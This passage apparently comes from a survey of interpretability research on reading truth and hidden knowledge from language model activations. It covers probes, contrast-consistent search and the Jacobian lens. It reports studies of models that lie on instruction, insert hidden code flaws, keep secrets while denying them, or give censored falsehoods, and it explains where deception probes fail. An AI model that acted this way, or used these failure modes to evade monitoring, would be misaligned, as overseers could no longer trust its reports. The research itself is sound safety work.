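The simple probe classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It gives the true statement at (−1, −3) a probability of being true of σ(−4), or about 2%, and the false one at (1, 3) about 98%. It makes these errors because the statements also vary along a diagonal, perhaps according to how famous the city is, and this variation affects the first number. The correction uses the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations spread around the average of their own group. Here Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Replacing θ with Σ⁻¹θ, about (2.22, −1.78), classifies all eight correctly.

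The uncorrected θ is better for altering the model, however. Adding (4, 0) to any of the false activations turns it into one of the true ones, so (1, 3) becomes (5, 3). If we instead move the average false activation along the corrected direction until the corrected probe gives it the same score as the average true one, it ends up at (0.44, −1.95) rather than at (2, 0), where the true activations are centred. Marks and Tegmark prove that under idealised conditions logistic regression arrives at the corrected direction. Logistic regression can therefore find a direction that classifies well but differs from the one along which the model represents truth.

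### Testing on other topics

A probe that works only on the subject it was trained on may have learned something about that subject rather than about truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B using only number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller". The probes identified correct Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method was used. Statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that both can be true. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

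The direction that separates true from false statements sometimes differed between topics, though. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger" and "smaller" statements had opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they had the same one. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for the city statements and their negations were roughly perpendicular, and they aligned only in later layers.

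The researchers suggest that a model represents other features alongside truth. One might be how closely two words are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China", which would correlate with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe fitted only to plain sentences would mix the two features, while one fitted to both kinds could use only features that track truth in both. Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved accuracy on other topics, which is consistent with this explanation. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark also considered two rival explanations: that models have no truth feature and represent only correlates of truth, and that they represent truth separately for each type of statement. They thought their results were evidence against the first, but were still somewhat unsure which explanation was right.

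### Changing the activations

The last step tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". While the model read a false statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations in the middle group that patching had identified. While it read a true one, they subtracted it. With D standing for P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured the effect on false statements as

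(D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

and used the mirror image for true statements. If D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones.

| Text used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
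|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities could make the model treat a false translation as a true one. In the first version of the paper, the original LLaMA-13B labelled true statements "TRUE" with an average probability of 77%, and the best intervention made it label them "FALSE" with 92%. The difference of means usually worked better than logistic regression, but the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

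The direction in the bottom row of the table, which only distinguished probable from improbable text, also had a large effect, even though it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the plain Spanish sentences, but they list the result among their open questions. So a large effect on one kind of statement does not establish that a direction represents truth. They also could not separate truth from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify", because all their statements were uncontroversial. Still, they made a good case that some models represent true and false statements along a shared direction and use it in answering. Ravfogel and colleagues later tried to explain this separation with their artificial language.

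### Searching without labels

The methods described so far depend on people knowing which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which is meant to work without that knowledge. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The most obvious difference between their activations is the final word, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe, p, that minimises the average over all pairs of

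[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1. A probe could minimise this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the right-hand term penalises lack of confidence and is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Both terms are needed, because outputting 0 for everything would minimise the right-hand term. Their sum gives a loss of 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 for outputs of 0 and 0, and 0.0025 for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05.

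This calculation uses no correct answers, so it cannot determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a probe cannot score below 50%. The confidence term always pushes the probe's output towards extreme values, so the output isn't a reliable measure of how certain the model is.

The paper tested the method on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. Across five models, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after they were adjusted to avoid favouring one label. The paper is known for this four-point gain. The method's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the method missed much of the information that a probe could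 read.

In a harder test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would keep answering wrongly while still representing the right answers. Most of the models were unaffected. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution about concluding that UnifiedQA still knew the answers it got wrong. It behaved much the same when the opening questions were answered correctly, so the unfamiliar format may have confused it. The probe's accuracy also held up only in the encoder, which reads the prompt. In the decoder, which writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test any model that was lying deliberately.

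### Other features that satisfy the same conditions

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had shown that some supervised probes fail on negated sentences, found that adding examples of negation to the training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on negated statements about companies still did poorly on negated statements about science. They also tried contrast-consistent search on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using simple sentences and their negations. The resulting probes had a very low loss, which means they were consistent and confident, but they did not track truth. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

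In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. Let h(q) be 1 if the question has the property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it does not. Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score by detecting whether the question mentions an animal. This means a low loss is no reason to think a probe tracks knowledge, and what it tracks must depend on which features stand out in the activations. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express every property.

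Researchers tested contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods by adding distractions to film reviews and giving them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the random words were present. Many of the probes instead identified the random word perfectly, including a substantial share of those from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values.

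In another experiment, the distraction in each prompt was the opinion of an expert called Alice on whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. This is a simple form of the old worry about a human simulator, because a representation of what somebody thinks is just as consistent under negation as a representation of what is true. Farquhar and colleagues note a simpler possibility, that the probe only detects whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

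A subtler version avoided that problem. The prompt explained that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, and the probe had to classify a text she had not yet commented on. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would give for texts about companies and the correct answer for all other texts. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

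Burns had hoped that truth-like features would be few enough to examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people can help a model predict internet text. They also found that the results of contrast-consistent search usually agreed with those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores logical consistency. This suggests that the results depended mostly on the contrast between "Yes" and "No" texts.

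One fix is to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) clusters the activations and normalises each cluster separately, which should cancel a difference like the one between "Banana" and "Shed". But this doesn't show which of the remaining features represents the model's own view.

### Using the model's own labels

In 2025, a group that included Burns took a different approach. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, do not look for a direction in the activations. Their algorithm searches for a complete set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. To score a set of labels, it hides one at a time and asks how probable the model considers it, given all the other examples and their labels:

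sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. This measure, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can infer from the other labelled examples. The score also includes simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct. There are far too many possible sets of labels to check, so the algorithm labels examples one by one and uses the change in the score to decide whether to accept each label.

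Contrast-consistent search had fallen well short of a probe trained with correct labels, but the new method matched fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels. It did so in three tests with Llama 3 models: checking solutions to maths problems, recognising common misconceptions, and judging which of two replies is more helpful. In all three, it also beat fine-tuning on labels from paid crowdworkers. The researchers used the method to train a chat assistant, which an automated judge preferred to one trained with human supervision.

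The objection about prominent features still applies. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that their method cannot elicit a concept that isn't already salient to the model. For example, if someone privately prefers poems about the sun, the algorithm cannot discover this and does no better than chance. The score also doesn't favor truth over other features. If every example ended in "Banana" or "Shed", labels that followed the word would be very easy to predict from one another. Because the method relies on the model's output probabilities, training against a fact could corrupt the labels too. For the Canberra model, "Sydney" might well be the most coherent answer. The method is therefore better suited to bringing out skills in a base model, as in the tests with Llama 3, than to finding what later training has suppressed.

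### Reading words the model has not written

A truth probe classifies a single statement as true or false. The Jacobian lens instead produces a list of words. It identifies the concepts that a model is poised to verbalize, whether or not it does so. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026).

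A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a small change in the activations at some layer, ℓ, would alter the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. In any single prompt, this mixes a general tendency to mention a concept with the use that the prompt happens to make of it. An activation for "spider" might push towards "8" in a question about legs and towards "web" in a story. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts:

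J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all positions t′ ≥ t

What should remain is the push towards the word "spider" itself. To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and applies W_U, the matrix with which the model normally turns its final activations into a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The readout consists of the highest-scoring tokens. J-space is the researchers' name for the activation patterns you can make by combining a few of these word directions.

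The readouts contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that "spider" appeared in the middle of the computation, although the model wrote only "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". In another test they replaced "France" with "China", and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Because replacing the patterns changed the answers, these tests show that the model used the unspoken concepts and did not merely represent them.

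The lens also revealed signs of concealment when Anthropic applied it to a model trained to insert hidden flaws into its code. On routine programming tasks, the readout at the start of the model's reply included "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when nothing in the reply looked wrong. The readout of an unmodified model included no such words.

The lens has several limitations for finding suppressed facts. It returns single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Canberra" in the readout would show that the concept was active, but not that the model represents Canberra as the capital. Its absence would be only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. When the researchers deleted the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model remained fluent and still recalled simple facts, so a fact can evidently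 reach the output by another route. The lens may also miss concepts in models trained not to say something, because it finds a concept through its tendency to produce a word, and training against that word might weaken the tendency while leaving the concept in place.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache question the finding that about 25 concepts can be active at once. They point out that the method extracts output tokens, so several entries may be redundant or may describe different aspects of one object or scene. In response, the researchers added an analysis that found about six coherent ideas in total, with one or two at each layer. Someone auditing a model should therefore be careful about counting entries as separate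 pieces of evidence, since "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" may be three tokens for one idea.

### When a probe detects the instruction

If probes can read truth, they might also be trained to detect lies. The easiest way to get examples is to tell a model to lie, but this creates a new problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had Gemma 3 models of four sizes answer 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. Linear probes on the final token of the reply separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

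But the models often failed to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. A detector of false answers should not have flagged these. Kumar compared the two groups:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it answered correctly despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

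The probe responded equally strongly in both cases, so it was detecting the state the deceptive prompt put the model in, not the falsehood of the reply. Kumar allows that this state might include something like an intention to deceive, but a probe that only detected which system prompt was in use would produce the same numbers. Either kind of probe might fail on the Canberra model, which says "Sydney" without any instruction to lie.

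The probes also failed to transfer between kinds of deception. Kumar took probes trained on instructed lies and tested them on a dataset in which the model's stated answer contradicts a separate estimate of its belief. Their AUROC ranged from 0.147 to 0.753, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In the two larger models, choosing a layer better suited to the new dataset did not help. The same question of transfer applies to sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

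The standard probes for the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance when the model wrote in unusual styles, such as those of a pirate or a poet. Adding four styles to the probes' training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to 0.983, which shows that the probes had failed because their training data was too narrow. Adding styles does not help the probes distinguish lying from having instructions to lie.

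### Controls

Because a probe may be reading probability or association instead of truth, its test set should include statements that are true but improbable, or false but probable. A probe for the Canberra model, trained on other subjects, should rate both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" as true. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a probe trained on probable and improbable text. Interventions should include the same comparison, since intervening along the probability direction also changed LLaMA-2's answers, and they should also be tested on negated statements.

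A probe may track whatever feature of the prompts is most prominent, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using their experiments to check for this. Researchers can add an irrelevant word or another person's opinion to each prompt at random and see whether the probe tracks it. A probe that passes this check may still track a distraction that wasn't tested. Researchers should also fit the probe from many random starting points, because an average can hide that half of the probes have learned something else.

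A probe trained to detect lying may instead detect the instruction to lie, so its training data has to separate the two. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes ignorance and failed attempts to lie, but the probe could still learn to detect the instruction unless the honest examples also include correct answers given under the deceptive prompt. The paper also tests each probe on kinds of lies that it was not trained on, which guards against a probe that detects only one scenario.

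The hardest control is establishing what the model believes before testing whether a probe can read it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs, checked those beliefs against the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. He compared four lie detectors on these models and on 31 open models prompted to lie. On prompted lies, all four did better as models became more capable. On the models with trained-in beliefs, both activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities got much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes part of that to his selecting beliefs that showed up in such reasoning. A probe's success on models told to lie is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model whose training has changed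 what it says.

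## What happens inside a model trained or told not to state what it knows

When developers fine-tune a model on the answers they want, they compute a loss for each batch of examples. The loss is high if the model gives those answers a low probability. They then calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

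The loss depends only on the output. Suppose two models both answer "Sydney" with 99% probability when asked for Australia's capital, but a probe can read "Canberra" from the activations of only one. Their losses are identical, so the training objective doesn't favour the model that has lost the fact. Whether training removes the fact depends on how the gradient propagates back from the answer into the layers that retrieved it.

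### How far the training signal reaches

A model with three numbers is enough to show the mechanism. Let t be a truth feature in a middle layer, equal to 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Later layers turn it into an answer score

z = at + b

and the model answers "yes" with probability σ(z). At the start a = 2 and b = 0, so the probability of "yes" is 88% for a true statement and 12% for a false one. The developers now train the model to answer "no" to everything. The loss for each statement is −ln(1 − σ(z)), which gives these gradients:

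with respect to b: σ(z)

with respect to a: tσ(z)

with respect to t: aσ(z)

The gradient reaching t starts at 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 for a true statement and 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 for a false one. The training therefore does act on the representation. It pushes t down for both kinds of statement, but about seven times harder for true ones, which brings the two groups closer together.

But every example also pushes b down, and lowering b is enough to produce the required answer. Once b has fallen to −6, a true statement has a score of −4 and the probability of "yes" is 1.8%. The gradient reaching t is then 2 × 0.018, or about 0.04. The model already gives the required answer almost every time, so further training changes little. If t is still intact at this point, it will probably remain so.

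In practice, training would change a as well. Suppose a and b both follow the gradient in very small steps, on equal numbers of true and false statements. By the time a true statement's score reaches −4, b is about −4.1 and a has dropped from 2 to about 0.09, so the gradient reaching t is below 0.002. After this training, the truth feature is still readable but barely affects the answer.

Both calculations hold t fixed to measure how strong the pull on it is, so they show that the feature is likely to survive but don't guarantee it. A real truth feature is computed by many weights in earlier layers, and the large early gradients reach those weights too. Big training steps could damage the feature before b has fallen far. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and over a long run this could wear away a computation that no longer affects any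 output. If the model still needs the feature for other training examples, those examples help preserve it.

### What the required answer depends on

In a fixed denial, the model must give the same answer to every statement, such as "no" or "I can't discuss that", whether the statement is true or false. It can therefore produce the answer without working out whether the statement is true.

Suppose the developers instead want the model to be reliably wrong, answering "no" to true statements and "yes" to false ones. The pushes on b from the two kinds of statement now cancel (0.88 and −0.88), while both kinds push a down. As a falls from 2 to below zero, the connection between the truth feature and the answer reverses. The gradient pulls the t values of true and false statements together while a is positive, but pushes them apart once a is negative. Training therefore ends up maintaining the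 feature, because a reliably wrong answer depends on it. A model with no information about the truth can expect to be wrong on only half of a set of new yes-or-no questions if half of them have the answer "yes".

The argument doesn't apply to every wrong answer. Almost any city is a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", so a model can get it wrong without knowing the right answer. A model can also memorise a wrong answer to each training question without retrieving the right one. The Canberra model always gives the same answer to the same question, so its "Sydney" is more like a fixed denial than a lie the model must work out each time.

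A model trained to imitate someone who knows less than it does still has to know some of the correct answers. If the training answers come from a student who knows the easy capitals and otherwise names the country's largest city, the model needs to know the capital for the easy questions and the largest city for the rest. Training on people's ratings can have the same structure, since raters sometimes reward answers that repeat their own mistakes.

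### Models trained to answer wrongly

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the truth can still be read from inside a model when it answers falsely. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each set both its correct answers and a second set of answers that follow a faulty rule. They trained models to give the correct answers when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty ones when it contained "Bob", so the name works much like the password in a password-locked model. Training eight open models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 sets produced 96 "quirky" models.

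The researchers then trained linear probes in Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls such probes underspecified. The two answers often differ in Bob's contexts, so applying the probe there shows which one it learned to detect.

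In the middle layers, the probes usually went on reporting the correct answer. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues placed each probe between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Results were less predictable in later layers, where some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

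The activations retained nearly all of the information even where these probes failed. A probe trained with correct answers in Bob's contexts reached 0.862, while one trained and tested in Alice's reached 0.867. A probe that stops working in a new context may therefore be reading the wrong direction in activations that still contain the fact.

The model has to work out the correct answer to follow some of Bob's rules but not others. The table shows results on the harder test for six topics, from logistic regression on pairs of activations, with one activation for each possible answer.

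| Topic | What Bob's answers go by | Does the rule need the correct answer? | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is positive | No | 0.92 |
| Is a review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | No | 0.92 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" | No | 0.86 |
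| Addition | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 0.81 |
| Multiplication | The same rule, applied to the true product | Yes | 0.88 |
| Subtraction | The same rule, applied to the true difference | Yes | 0.49 |

The first three rows have some of the highest values, but they should have the lowest if the model kept representing the correct answer only where applying the faulty rule required it. This is weaker evidence about fixed denials than it seems, because the same model also had to answer correctly for Alice. The correct answer was therefore useful throughout training, and the gradient from Alice's examples would have helped preserve the model's representation of it. A model trained to answer falsely in every context has no examples that do this.

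The arithmetic prompts also make the knowledge more likely to survive because they give the sum first and the name last. These models process text from left to right, so whatever they compute about the sum before reaching the name is the same for Alice and Bob.

The fine-tuning method may also have helped keep the truth readable. In the main experiments the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. When they let all the weights change, the share recovered fell from 76% to 69% for the best method and from 68% to 57% for the difference of means. This fits the expectation that survival depends on how freely training can alter earlier layers, though the truth remained readable either way.

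Whether the models used what the probes read is less clear. Mallen and colleagues tested this by reflecting the activations across the probe's boundary, which turns a "true" reading into an equally strong "false" one:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · w]w

Here μ is the average activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Reflection along the difference of means changed the models' answers far more than reflection along the direction from logistic regression. But the difference-of-means reflection had a relatively small effect in the middle layers, where the difference-of-means probes transferred best from Alice to Bob. The researchers suggest that the models may perform poorly when their activations are altered. It's also possible that some of what the middle-layer probes detect has little influence on Bob's answers.

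They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of false answers. It records the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how unusual the outputs for a new question are by comparison. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on the three topics where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it was not just responding to the name "Bob", although that alone could have produced the high score.

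Without Alice, the experiment is closer to the Canberra model, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe was then used to classify activations by which copy they came from. It separated the copies perfectly for four of the models, mostly within the first three layers, and almost perfectly for the smallest. On the models before fine-tuning, the best probes had an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

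The probe that seemed to detect dishonesty in models trained on wrong answers may have been detecting the mark that any fine-tuning leaves on the activations. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these copies apart just as well, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

Zolfaghari argues that the two signals are largely separate because their directions barely overlap, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05, where 1 would mean identical directions. This is weak evidence, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two fine-tuning runs on different data could leave marks in different directions even if neither had anything to do with honesty. Removing the mark left by the random data also lowered the honesty probe's confidence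 somewhat, so the signals are not completely separate.

Two further tests did not strengthen the case. On reworded versions of the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Adding the direction to the activations had small and inconsistent effects on how often the honest copy answered wrongly, and strong additions often made it repeat one word. Zolfaghari notes that the models in these two tests may have been trained with different settings from the others, because the original computing environment was lost. The poor result on reworded questions could therefore have more than one cause.

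Even a perfect result would not have shown that the dishonest copy still represents the correct answers, because the probe compares one model with another rather than true statements with false ones inside a single model. Zolfaghari does not claim that the copy still knows the truth.

### Models trained to deny or refuse

A model can also use a fact constantly while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another receives an encoded instruction with each prompt, for instance to reply as a telegram, and follows the instruction without revealing it. A third tailors its advice to one gender but claims to have no information about the user's gender. The training text never states the secret word or the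 user's gender, so the models have to infer them.

The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the gender model to choose between two answers, each correct for a different gender, such as recommended amounts of iron. All three kinds of model did much better than they had before fine-tuning, and about as well as an ordinary model that had been given the secret outright. This behaviour shows that the models use the information they deny having, which few probing experiments establish.

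A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret from the tested model's reply, either alone or together with information from the activations. This information could come from the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens that applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to a middle layer. The auditor could also receive a list of the words whose own activations most resemble those at that layer, or descriptions of the active features found by a sparse autoencoder. The table compares the auditor's scores, out of 100, for ordinary prompts and for direct demands to reveal the secret. Guessing the user's gender at random would score 50.

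| Secret | What the auditor saw | Ordinary prompts | Direct demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| Word | Reply and logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 |
| Encoded instruction | Reply only | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Encoded instruction | Reply and most similar words | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| User's gender | Reply only | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| User's gender | Reply and feature descriptions | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The secret word is easy to read from the model's activations when it gives hints, but almost unreadable when it refuses a direct demand. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, as we would expect of a fixed denial. The knowledge remains in the weights, since the model uses it again when next asked for a hint, but the activations during the refusal rarely contain it. Someone who probes a model only while it refuses could wrongly conclude that it has lost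 the fact.

The gender model's activations, by contrast, carry the user's gender even in replies that deny having the information. This is plausibly because gender was relevant to nearly every reply in the secret part of its training, so the model may retrieve it whenever a user speaks in the first person. The auditor scored 50.0 when it received feature descriptions from the original model instead, so the signal came from the fine-tuning.

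These results depend on choosing the right tool for each secret. The logit lens, which worked well for the secret word, lowered the auditor's score on the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 18.5 on ordinary prompts. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models, which biased the activations towards the secrets and made the reading tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. Zolfaghari's control shows the same problem: narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that would be absent if the model had learned the information more naturally.

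Simple changes to the input worked better than reading activations for two of the three secrets. When the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, the auditor scored over 95 on both the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked slightly better. Training had therefore hidden these secrets without removing them. Neither method scored above 8 for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language raised the success rate.

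All the models considered so far were built for research, and their secrets may be unintentionally easy to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models may refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly.

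To build the test, the researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and reported results on the other 90. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts generated by GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and checked by a different model. For the main measure, they asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

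Two methods that didn't change the model's weights worked especially well. One preceded the question with 16 unrelated questions that the model had answered truthfully. The other dropped the chat format and gave the model a document to continue, in which a censored Chinese system had already replied to the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.

| Model | Facts recovered from usual answers | Facts recovered by the better of the two methods | Better method |
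|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | Truthful examples |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 61% | Unfinished document |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | Truthful examples |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | Unfinished document |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | Unfinished document |

Ordinary text was enough to bring out most of the tested facts, and neither method supplied any of them, so the commercial developers' censorship had left those facts in place. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 98% on the same measure. The remaining gap could consist of facts that the censorship removed, facts that a better prompt would reveal or facts that the model never learned. Telling these apart would require testing the same model from before its censorship training. The researchers preferred questions that sometimes drew truthful answers over ones that the model always refused, so the percentages don't indicate how much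 knowledge survives on censored subjects in general.

Further fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects recovered 73% of the facts, compared with 61% for the best prompt. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the extra facts count as disabled rather than hidden. The method that had worked best on the secret-keeping models, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, recovered fewer facts than simply asking. A method's success on models built for research is evidently a poor guide to whether it will work on other models.

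Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own falsehoods. They showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as though another system had written them, and it classified them as accurate or inaccurate with a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of its success rates on truthful and untruthful answers). GPT-4.1 mini achieved 92% on the same task. The smaller Qwen model reached 83%, but only 34% when the researchers asked it directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate. The model can therefore use the relevant knowledge to judge a claim, even though it doesn't use it when it answers or confesses.

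Linear probes gave mixed results. The researchers trained them on pairs of identical statements about subjects unrelated to China, with one copy following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. Balanced accuracy on the censored answers was 83% for the smaller model and 71% for the larger one. The larger model's probe flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. Nobody had instructed the models to lie in these answers, so the probes must have detected more than an instruction. The researchers consider this evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true, but the probes may instead have responded to something else that censored answers share, such as evasive or official-sounding language.

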